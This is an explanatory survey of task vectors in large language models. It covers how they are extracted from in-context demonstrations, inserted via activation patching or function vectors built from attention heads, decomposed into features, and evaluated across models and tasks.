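# Task vectors in large language models: how they are found, when they emerge, and how to encourage them

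## In-context learning and the idea of a task vector

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a large language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A task vector is a list of numbers copied from the model's internal state while it processes such examples. Inserting the vector into the model when it runs on a prompt without the examples makes it do the same task. Researchers study how much of in-context learning a single vector can account for, and how the model comes to form one.

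Given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a capable model continues with "light". Each input-output pair in the prompt is a demonstration, "dark" is the query, and the arrow between an input and its output is the separator token. The prompt does not name the task, so the model has to infer something like the rule "give the opposite" from two pairs of words and apply it to a new word. Without the demonstrations, the prompt would be "dark →", which is a zero-shot prompt. It leaves the task open, since "light", "darker" and the French "sombre" would all be reasonable continuations.

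Much of this vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. They tested the model on more than two dozen datasets without updating its weights, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations in a "few-shot" prompt. Their zero-shot prompts still contained an instruction in ordinary language. Task-vector experiments mostly use zero-shot prompts with only the query and separator, so a low score may reflect the missing instruction. For example, a model that scores near zero on "dark →" may do perfectly well when asked for an opposite.

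Brown and colleagues left open whether a model doing in-context learning learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Later work named these possibilities task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to outputs, and task recognition, in which it identifies a familiar task. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026) sets out this distinction. Models often keep much of their accuracy when the demonstrations carry false labels, which suggests task recognition, but larger models can also follow a mapping that contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words, which suggests task learning. Early task-vector research mostly used antonyms, capital cities and translations, which are closer to task recognition. A vector that works for these tasks may need only enough information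 to pick one known task out of many.

### From prompt to answer in a transformer

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model common in this research, has 28 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is the list of numbers that represents the token at that depth. In GPT-3, this list is 12,288 numbers long.

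A layer adds to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m_ℓ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), and a_{ℓj} is the output of its j-th attention head. A hidden state is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The residual stream is convenient for experiments because a researcher can take a vector from one run of the model and add it to the sum in another run without changing the weights.

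Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights, which sum to one, to the current token and the tokens before it. It then takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens' hidden states and adds a transformed version of the result to the current token's hidden state. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, each with its own pattern of weights. An MLP works on each position separately, transforming the information already there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, also associates MLPs with retrieving stored facts. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the hidden state of the prompt's final token.

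In the antonym prompt, that final token is the last arrow. The model therefore has to predict "light" from the hidden state at that arrow, and information about "hot → cold" can reach that position only through attention heads.

### The hypothesis

Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the transformer. ICL computes T([S, x]), where the square brackets stand for one prompt that contains both. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that on many tasks this computation splits into two stages. The first turns S into a vector θ(S). The second applies the rule that this vector encodes to x, without going back to the demonstrations:

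T([S, x]) ≈ f(x; θ(S))

The function f is the same transformer, run on the query alone with θ(S) inserted at an intermediate layer. θ(S) must depend on S and not on the query x. Changing the query from "dark" to "wet" should leave θ(S) unchanged. Replacing the demonstrations with other antonym pairs should barely change it, while replacing them with pairs of English and French words should change it a lot.

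This idea comes from statistical learning theory, where a learning algorithm uses training examples to choose a function from a family by fixing its parameters. A simple linear classifier, for example, computes θ · x, and once training has fixed θ, the examples can be discarded. In the task vector hypothesis, the demonstrations are the training set, the earlier layers act as the learning algorithm, and the task vector is the fitted parameter.

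The architecture does not guarantee such a split. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the states over "hot → cold, up → down" cannot depend on "dark", which comes after them. But the last arrow comes after both the demonstrations and the query, so its heads can attend to both at every layer, and T could in principle be any function of the two together. Hendel and colleagues mention nearest-neighbour prediction as an example of what ICL might do instead. A model working that way would compare "dark" with each demonstrated input, find the closest and base its answer on the output paired with it. Which demonstration matters would then depend on the query, so a summary made without the query could not safely leave any of them out.

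How much the hypothesis asks becomes clearer from an identity that Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derive for a single attention head at a position after the demonstrations:

u = w u′ + b

Here u is the head's output, u′ is what the same head would output with its attention to the demonstrations blocked, w is the share of attention that falls on the other tokens, and b is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations. The identity is exact for each input, but w and b can change with the query and differ between heads, of which GPT-J has 448. A task vector is supposed to represent the combined effect of all these terms with one fixed list of numbers at one point in the network.

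That is a demanding requirement, and how often a fixed vector meets it is an empirical question. Xiong and colleagues found w and b fairly stable across queries from the same task, which may help explain why fixed vectors work as well as they do. They also report that such vectors fall short on complex tasks, where the output depends on fine-grained interactions with the input. Where the approximation holds, the model no longer has to process the demonstrations again for every query.

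Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, state the same idea in terms of probability. With y for the answer and v for an unobserved "task concept", they write

P(y | x, S) = ∫ P(y | x, v) P(v | S) dv

The demonstrations S determine how likely each task is, and the answer then depends on the query and the task. As before, S affects the answer only through v. If the demonstrations leave almost no doubt about the task, P(v | S) concentrates around one value and the integral reduces to a prediction from a single vector. If they fit several tasks, a single vector is at best a compromise among them.

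### How to tell whether a vector works

The standard test runs the model on the same queries in three ways: with demonstrations (ordinary ICL), with a zero-shot prompt, and with the zero-shot prompt plus the candidate vector. The first two provide upper and lower reference points for the third, which Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) call task vector prompting (TVP) in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. By their definition, a task vector has formed if TVP performs close to ICL and better than the zero-shot prompt. The vectors of Hendel and colleagues, for example, kept around 80–90% of ICL accuracy, while the zero-shot prompt reached only 10–20%.

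The vector's score has to be compared with both the zero-shot score and the ICL score. If a model already answers most queries on a zero-shot prompt, a high score with the vector means little. If ICL scores only 30%, a vector that scores 28% has preserved nearly all of ICL's performance. The queries also have to vary while the vector stays fixed. Otherwise, a vector that only encoded the word "light" would pass the test on "dark →" without representing antonyms.

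Scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. Todd and colleagues count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so ICL scores 100% by construction and the vector's score is the share of ICL performance it recovers. The baseline also varies. With no vector inserted, GPT-J averaged 5.5% across six tasks on their zero-shot prompts, but 39.1% on prompts whose demonstrations had shuffled outputs, presumably because even wrong pairs show what kind of answer to give. Improvements over these two baselines are therefore not directly comparable. For small models trained on numerical tasks, Yang and colleagues measure prediction error instead of accuracy, so ICL scores lower than the baseline.

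Kwon and colleagues object that accuracy is too coarse a measure because it depends only on whether the top answer is right. A run that gives "light" a probability of 90% scores the same as one that gives it 35%, as long as no other word is more probable. They propose measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities under the inserted vector and those under ICL, averaged over queries. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. On four classification benchmarks and two models, smaller divergence went with higher accuracy, and most correlations exceeded 0.6 in magnitude. The finer measure is useful for designing better vectors, but it does not overturn the ranking that accuracy gives.

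### Correlation and cause

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. Suppose a researcher collects hidden states at the last arrow from antonym prompts and from translation prompts, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The probe may well succeed, but Barez and colleagues explain why this would be weak evidence that the model uses the task information. The information may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later layers, or the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the task, such as the presence of French words.

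Inserting the vector tests whether it affects the model's answer. If the model answers "light" to "dark →" with the vector and something else without it, and nothing else has changed, the vector caused the difference. Replacing an activation in one run with an activation from another is usually called patching. Todd and colleagues say they aim to find "causal features rather than just correlations". By that standard, a plot in which hidden states cluster neatly by task is suggestive but not enough.

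A successful insertion shows only that the vector is sufficient to trigger the task on a zero-shot prompt. In an ordinary ICL run, every later layer can still access the demonstrations, so the model might use them directly and make little use of the vector. Testing this takes a further experiment, such as inserting the vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrates another, as Hendel and colleagues did. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that such interventions can affect several features at once, or produce the right behaviour through pathways that do not correspond to a clean mechanism. The vector also need not contain the procedure for the task. Todd and colleagues regard it as a trigger for a procedure that the model carries out itself.

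### One name for two things, and several names for one

The term "task vector" is older than this line of research and first meant something else. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used it for a direction in weight space. They fine-tuned a model, that is, trained it further on one task, and subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

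(In this formula θ stands for the weights of a model, whereas in the hypothesis above it stands for the vector.) Adding τ to the original weights makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. Subtraction can be useful when the task is something the model shouldn't do. For example, subtracting a vector for toxic text cut the share of toxic outputs from GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8%.

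A weight-space task vector has one entry for every weight. For a model the size of GPT-3, that is 175 billion numbers, compared with 12,288 for a hidden state. It requires training, and it changes the model's behaviour on every prompt until it is removed. An activation-space task vector comes from running the model on a prompt and affects only the runs into which a researcher inserts it. Hendel and colleagues knew of the earlier usage and deliberately reused the name because they considered the motivation similar, and the term has had both meanings since.

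Several groups reported task vectors in activation space in 2023. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied ICL prompts for capital cities, uppercasing and past tenses, and found that a key step often reduces to adding one vector, typically by the MLPs. Hendel and colleagues used the whole hidden state at the separator token. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of a few attention heads and called the result a function vector (FV), describing Hendel's version as a "cousin". Liu and colleagues built "in-context vectors" from the main directions of variation in the demonstrations' hidden states.

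These vectors are applied differently. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* that the method of Hendel and colleagues replaces the hidden state at the final token, which erases what earlier layers computed there, while a function vector is added to the existing state. In the broad sense, a "task vector" is any activation from a prompt with demonstrations that makes the model do the task on a zero-shot prompt, and "function vector" is the narrower term for one built from attention heads.

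## Copying one hidden state into a prompt without demonstrations

In an ordinary run, the last arrow can attend to both the query and the demonstrations at every layer, which mixes the two stages of the task vector hypothesis. Hendel and colleagues separated the stages by using two runs linked only by one hidden state.

### The procedure

Take the task of naming a country's capital and LLaMA 13B, a model with 40 layers whose hidden states are lists of 5,120 numbers.

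1. Write a prompt with demonstrations that ends in a query of no interest, such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →". Peru is the dummy query.
2. Run the model on this prompt and save the hidden state of the last arrow after layer L. This saved state is the task vector θ(S).
3. Start a second run on a prompt that holds only the real query, "Egypt →".
4. After layer L of the second run, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with θ(S) and let the remaining layers finish. If the vector carries the task, the model answers "Cairo".

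Step 4 overwrites everything the first L layers computed at the second arrow, so any other token could replace that arrow. The hidden states over "Egypt" are unchanged, and attention heads in later layers can attend to them. The model therefore has to produce the answer from the copied vector, which contains no information about Egypt, and a representation of Egypt that it formed without demonstrations.

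The dummy query keeps the copied state from containing the real query's answer. If the first prompt ended in "Egypt →", the arrow's state might already contain "Cairo" by layer L, and copying it would transfer the answer instead of the task. With "Peru" as the dummy query, a leak would push the model towards "Lima" and lower the score. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query, which removes the leak more directly, but this performed poorly, perhaps because separators seldom appear without an input before them.

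The layer L is a free parameter. They tried different layers on a development set and kept the best one, which was at an intermediate depth in every model. The layer has to be chosen on separate data because, with 40 layers to try, one could score well by luck. Later papers used the same method with different settings. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) uses 60 demonstrations per prompt and picks a layer for each task by its accuracy over 100 patched runs. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses eight demonstrations and 50 development queries.

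### Results on 18 tasks

The original experiments covered 18 tasks with single-token answers: six algorithmic ones on letters and lists, and four each on translation, grammar and word forms, and factual knowledge. The seven models were LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. The vector's average of 80–90% of ICL accuracy, mentioned earlier, comes from these experiments. For LLaMA 13B, the mean over the 18 tasks works out at 79% with the vector, 87% with demonstrations and 15% with neither. Individual tasks varied much more:

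| Task (LLaMA 13B) | Bare prompt | With vector | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is weak evidence, since the model mostly repeats the first item anyway. Nearly all the vector and ICL scores are multiples of 2%, so each task probably had about 50 queries, and a gap of a few points on one task means little. Some gaps are too large to be explained by the small sample. In Pythia 2.8B, the vector for English-to-Spanish translation scored 26% against 76% for ICL, although the vector for Spanish-to-English nearly matched ICL (76% against 82%).

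Models occasionally scored higher with the vector than with the demonstrations it came from. On "next letter", Pythia 12B scored 96% with the vector and 76% with ICL, and GPT-J scored 100% and 86% respectively. One possible reason is that the letters in the demonstrations interfere with the later layers, which can't happen in the second run because its prompt has no demonstrations.

### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

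Without demonstrations in the prompt, the later layers can get the task only from the vector. To test whether the demonstrations or the vector determines the output when both are present, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. The two tasks take the same inputs but give different outputs. For example, the demonstrations put verbs into the past tense ("go → went"), while the vector comes from a prompt that turns them into gerunds ("go → going").

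| Demonstrated task | Inserted vector | Accuracy on demonstrated task, no insertion | Accuracy on inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 96% | 95% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |

The model mostly followed the vector, even though the demonstrations in the prompt conflicted with it. If the model had answered by comparing the query with each demonstration, it should have kept producing past tenses.

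This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it covers only three pairs of easy tasks. The scores count only answers to the inserted task, so they don't show whether the misses in the lower two rows were answers to the demonstrated task. The insertion also erases any information about the demonstrated task that had accumulated at the arrow in the first L layers. The test shows that the later layers do not reconstruct that information from the demonstrations.

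*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar result with abstract patterns. The demonstrations follow either the pattern ABA or ABB, and the query gives only the first two symbols. Without demonstrations, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 8%. Copying the outputs of 16 of its 208 attention heads from a run with ten demonstrations raised these figures to 56% and 73%. The same two-symbol prompt produced A or B depending on which run supplied the activations. Because both runs shared the query, the copied outputs could have leaked the answer itself. As a check, copying only the nine heads that retrieve the answer gave only 18% on ABA.

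A task vector can also help when the prompt already demonstrates the same task. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), accuracy on knowledge tasks was 62% with a single demonstration, and inserting the task vector raised it to 76%. With three demonstrations the gain was smaller, from 78% to 84%.

### What the vector contains

Hendel and colleagues tested whether θ(S) depends on the task rather than on the particular examples. They made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which places similar vectors near each other, each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same category tended to be neighbours.

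Li and colleagues could identify the task almost perfectly from the hidden states of many formatting tokens, including some whose states did almost nothing when inserted into a zero-shot prompt. Differences in vocabulary between tasks don't fully explain this, because identification accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that drew on the same words.

Another way to inspect the vector is to apply the model's output layer to it, as if it were the final hidden state, and list the most probable words. For LLaMA 13B, the list for capitals included "Paris", "capital" and "cities". The list for French to English included "English" and "translate", and the one for "previous letter" included "alphabet" and "preceding". Words such as "translate" never appeared in the prompts, so the model must have supplied them. But the lists also included "Mason", "Stuart" and "Battle", which have no obvious connection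 to the tasks.

Other models gave different kinds of list. GPT-J's vector for gerunds produced gerunds such as "getting", "storing" and "working", which are examples of the output rather than descriptions of the task. Pythia 12B's vector for French to English produced only fragments such as "in", "and" and "m". It still raised accuracy from 14% to 68%, so a vector can evidently work even when its list doesn't reveal the task.

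#### Splitting the vector into features

Researchers can examine a task vector in more detail with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable thing, which researchers identify from the texts that activate the feature most. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this technique to task vectors, mainly in Gemma 1 2B. At first, the autoencoder returned many irrelevant features and the rebuilt vector lost much of its effect, partly because a task vector averaged over many prompts differs from the individual states on which the autoencoder was trained.

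Their solution, which they call task vector cleaning, starts from the autoencoder's feature weights w and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

NLL(w) + λ‖w‖₁

NLL(w) is the model's error on zero-shot prompts with the rebuilt vector added, and the second term penalises using many features. Cleaning removed about 70% of the active features in Gemma 1 2B and kept the vector's effect. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, an earlier post on the same project, reports that the number of features fell from about 100 to between 8 and 15 in Phi-3 Mini.

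The remaining features included "task-execution" features, which activate just before a text completes an instance of the task. In "hot and cold", for example, the antonym feature activates on "and". In ICL prompts, about 90% of these features' activation falls on the arrows. Adding one of them to a zero-shot prompt recovers part of the vector's effect, usually on one task and closely related ones. Translations from English into different languages share one feature, and other features apparently encode the target language.

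The researchers also found "task-detection" features, which activate almost only on the outputs of demonstrations. Removing these features substantially reduced the activation of the matching execution features in all but two tasks (person to profession and present to gerund).

Some execution features seem to represent a type of output more than a rule. The past-tense feature activates wherever a past-tense verb should come next, even if no present-tense verb came before it. GPT-J's list of gerunds also suggests this. For familiar tasks, the later layers may need only "give a past tense here", since they can get the verb from the query.

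Cleaning also changes the vector it is meant to explain. Cleaned vectors sometimes work better than the originals, and at earlier layers, so some of their content may come from the optimisation. The post describes the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. The single-feature tests are more convincing because they show that a recognisable direction can trigger the task by itself.

Horiba and colleagues instead chose their directions in advance. For a task with the labels "positive" and "negative", one component of the vector favours both labels over all other words, a second favours the correct label over the wrong one, and the rest is a residual. Tuning the strengths of the first two components usually improved accuracy on four classification tasks. Tuning along random directions sometimes helped a lot too, so this split is probably not the only good one.

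### Other ways to insert a vector

Researchers are interested in these vectors partly because a stored vector avoids most of the computation that demonstrations add. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) estimates that demonstrations filling 1,000 to 16,000 tokens multiply the computation per query by 10 to 269. Researchers have tried several ways to insert a stored vector.

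Hendel and colleagues replace the old state h, while Todd and colleagues add their function vector v to it:

h ← h + v

Addition is sensitive to scale, because a vector with a small norm barely changes a hidden state with a large one. Li and colleagues could not get added function vectors to work on Gemma 3 at all, although replacement worked. They suspect that the cause is Gemma 3's normalisation and the growing size of its hidden states.

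Horiba and colleagues add a difference. They run the model on each of N queries twice, with and without demonstrations, and average the change in the final token's hidden state:

d = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i^demo − h_i^query)

Subtracting the hidden state of the run without demonstrations removes much of what the query contributes. To handle differences in scale, the resulting vector d is then added in proportion to the length of the receiving state h: h ← h + λ‖h‖ d/‖d‖.

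Liu and colleagues use as their in-context vector the principal direction along which activations differ between the demonstrated inputs and outputs. They add this vector at every layer and token, then rescale the result.

Other methods learn how to combine activations from different parts of the model. Implicit in-context learning (I2CL) stores activations from attention and MLPs and mixes them into the query's run with coefficients fitted for each layer. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a weighted sum of attention head outputs and learned the weights by gradient descent. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) found that function vectors for instructions gave higher accuracy when applied in a distributed way than when added as one combined vector.

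All these methods except I2CL insert something that stays the same for every query. Woo and colleagues tested a correction that varies with the query, which they call Attention-Patching. At each layer it adds zΔW + Δb to the attention output, where z comes from the current run, and ΔW and Δb come from a regression on pairs of runs with and without demonstrations. They compared it with the earlier methods on 12 classification benchmarks. Average accuracies were:

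| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 73.5% | 82.2% | 61.0% |
| Replaced state | 71.3% | 81.5% | 66.0% |
| Function vector | 73.5% | 85.0% | 56.9% |
| In-context vector | 74.5% | 82.2% | 60.4% |
| I2CL | 74.6% | 82.7% | 64.9% |
| Attention-Patching | 80.7% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| ICL | 78.6% | 87.9% | 68.5% |

On two of the three models, replacing the hidden state gave slightly worse results than leaving it unchanged. These models already answer most questions correctly without demonstrations, so overwriting a state can remove more useful information than it adds. This could hardly happen in the original experiments, where the prompt without demonstrations gave almost no indication of the task.

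Attention-Patching has the advantage of 25 labelled examples per class, and it acts on every layer. A fairer test of fixed vectors keeps the same data and layers but fits only Δb, which is the same for every query. This version scored 72.8% on Llama 3.2 3B, below the zero-shot score, while ΔW alone scored 80.6%. On these benchmarks, nearly all the benefit came from ΔW, whose effect depends on the input.

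No fixed method is best on every task. In tests by Xiong and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, a function vector scored higher than a replaced hidden state on translation (64% against 53%) but much lower on uppercasing (51% against 88%). In-context vectors stayed close to the zero-shot score on both tasks.

### More tasks and newer models

The basic result has held up on newer models, though less uniformly than the first averages suggested. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, reading the vector from the colon after "A" in a question-and-answer format. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, accuracy with the vector rose with the number of demonstrations in the source prompt, roughly as ICL accuracy did. On the other two, both counting tasks, the vector recovered less than half of ICL accuracy at every model size. In Qwen3, it recovered less than half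 on four tasks, including English-to-French translation.

Xiong and colleagues also tested replacing a hidden state in four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. On uppercasing, accuracy was 87–95% with the vector, 100% with ICL and 0% with the bare prompt. On translation, accuracy was 30–53% with the vector and 66–71% with ICL, so the vector reached about 46–75% of ICL accuracy. This translation result is a large effect for one hidden state, but it is well below the 80–90% average in the original study.

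Most of these tasks are similar to the original 18. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested a much broader set of 3,096 tasks derived from Alpaca, a set of written instructions with example answers. The tasks include rewriting sentences, classifying topics and generating text. For each test, they gave Llama 3 8B seven demonstrations, inserted the resulting vector into a prompt with a new input, and had another language model score the output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

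On a random 1,000 of these tasks, average correctness with the vector stayed below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer. Across the whole dataset, the vector did better than the zero-shot prompt but worse than ICL. It worked very well on some tasks. Given "World Cup football results" and a vector for sorting topics into technology, business, travel or sports, the model answered "Sports", where the zero-shot run had begun "A list of the". With a vector for imperatives, it turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". But with a vector for sorting items by type, it only reordered "Banana, Pen, Shark", although with ICL it labelled each item correctly.

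The absolute marks depend on the judge and come from one model, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier percentages. Format marks were consistently higher than correctness marks. This gap is more informative, because it means the vector often got the model to produce the right kind of answer but not the correct one. The researchers suggest that the model may still have the list of options, classes A, B, C and D, but have lost what each letter stands for.

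## Building the vector from attention heads

The hidden state at the last token contains everything the layers have added there, much of it unrelated to the task. Todd and colleagues first averaged this hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to GPT-J's hidden state on zero-shot prompts. At layer 12, this made the model produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a vector with less unrelated information, they looked at the attention heads, since only heads can bring information about the demonstrations to the last token.

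### Measuring the effect of each head

Their method, causal mediation analysis, measures how much of an effect passes through one intermediate part of a system. It works as follows for GPT-J, which has 448 heads.

1. For each task t, run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations each, using only prompts that it answers correctly. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts. Call the average ā_ℓj^t for head j in layer ℓ.
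2. Write 25 further prompts for the task and shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, so that inputs and outputs no longer match.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer y rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

   CIE(a_ℓj | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_ℓj := ā_ℓj^t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

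4. Repeat this for every head and every shuffled prompt, then average over the M prompts of each task and over the N tasks. The result is the head's average indirect effect (AIE):

   AIE(a_ℓj) = (1/N) Σ_t (1/M) Σ_i CIE(a_ℓj | p̃_i^t)

5. Take the set A of heads with the highest AIE and sum their averages for the task. The sum is the function vector:

   v_t = Σ_{a_ℓj ∈ A} ā_ℓj^t

Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y after the prompt p̃, and the symbol := means "replaced by".

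Suppose the shuffled prompt is "hot → down, up → bright, dull → cold, wet →", the correct answer is "dry", and the model gives "dry" a probability of 0.10. Replacing one head's output with its average over good antonym prompts raises the probability to 0.24, so the head's CIE on this prompt is 0.14. If the rise on a second shuffled antonym prompt is 0.06, the head's mean effect on antonyms is 0.10. If its mean effect on capital cities is 0.04, its AIE over the two tasks is 0.07. A head that raises the probability of "dry" only from 0.10 to 0.11 would rank much lower.

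The shuffled prompts lack the rule that connects inputs to outputs, so a head scores well if its average output helps to restore that rule. The average comes from 100 prompts with different queries, so it can carry little information about the answer to any particular query.

For GPT-J, N is 18 and A contains ten heads, because accuracy on most tasks levels off at about ten heads. The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs change. These heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) selects heads in the same way but sums their outputs on a single prompt, instead of averaging them over many prompts, to study how that prompt forms its own vector.

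Substituting one head at a time keeps the search simple, but it can miss heads that matter only in combination.

### Results on GPT-J

Todd and colleagues added the vector to the last token's hidden state at layer 9, about a third of the way through the model. Average accuracies on six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals) were:

| Vector added | Shuffled demonstrations | Zero-shot prompt |
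|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average hidden state of a layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The average hidden state does nearly as well as the function vector on shuffled prompts. On zero-shot prompts it barely helps, while the function vector, built from the outputs of ten heads, raises accuracy tenfold. This is presumably because shuffled demonstrations still show what kind of answer is expected, but in a zero-shot prompt the vector has to supply that too.

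These scores cover only queries that GPT-J answers correctly with ten demonstrations. Removing this filter lowered accuracy only slightly, and on only a few tasks.

Results varied widely between tasks. In a separate test on zero-shot prompts, the vector scored 83.2% on capital cities, 48.2% on antonyms and 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 additional tasks it averaged 46.1%, and on a few, such as synonyms and sentiment, it had hardly any effect.

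### Other templates and ordinary sentences

The vectors came from prompts in a "Q: … A: …" format. To see whether the vectors depended on this format, Todd and colleagues tried 20 other templates with different labels and separators, such as "input: … output: …". Zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. Accuracy with the vector also varied more between templates, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

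A harder test used ordinary sentences, with nothing resembling a list of examples. The researchers replaced x with a word, added the antonym vector to the last token and to each token generated after it, and checked whether the correct antonym appeared within five tokens.

| Sentence to complete | GPT-J | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
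| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence is a request for a synonym, but the model still gave the antonym about half the time. Other vectors sometimes had effects beyond their intended task. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours", and in another case it also translated the rest of the sentence into French.

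### Does the vector only promote likely answers?

Applying the model's output layer to the vectors gives some support to a simpler explanation, that each vector raises the probability of a set of suitable words. The past-tense vector decodes to verbs such as "received" and "changed", and the vector for capitals decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". But the antonym vector decodes to words about opposition, such as "negate", and the French vector decodes to word fragments.

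Todd and colleagues tested this by optimising a new vector to decode to the same 100 top words, with almost the same probabilities. The new vector scored 4.8% on antonyms, against 48.2% for the original, and 58.1% on capitals, against 83.2%. Matching all 50,000 or so words in the vocabulary raised the antonym score to 39.6% but lowered the capitals score to 29.0%. The list of likely outputs therefore accounts for part of the effect, and how much depends on the task.

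Antonyms also rule out another simple account, in which the vector is a fixed offset from each input word to its output. Suppose that adding v to the vector w for "big" gave the vector w′ for "small". Since "big" is also the opposite of "small", adding v again should lead back:

w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w, so 2v = 0

An offset of zero would leave every word unchanged. A single vector can produce antonyms in both directions only if later layers combine it with the query nonlinearly.

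### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks in a regular way, arithmetic on them should produce vectors for new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They made one vector for copying the last item, one for giving the capital of the first item and one for copying the first item, and combined them:

v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

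The subtraction should remove "first" and "copy" and leave "last" and "capital", so the model answers "Paris". They compared the combined vector with one taken directly from demonstrations of the composed task. This time they counted all queries, including those the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

| Task on the last item | ICL | Direct vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
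| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector beat the direct one on seven of the eight tasks, and it beat ICL on three. But on past tenses and plurals it recovered only about a third of ICL accuracy. All eight tasks combine picking an item from a list with transforming it, so the results don't show that any two tasks can be added together. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work here because separate mechanisms handle the two steps.

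### The same task from an instruction

If a vector represents a task in general, it should not depend on how the prompt conveys the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) by repeating the procedure with short instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", in place of demonstrations. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the instruction with unrelated text of similar length and probability. The resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

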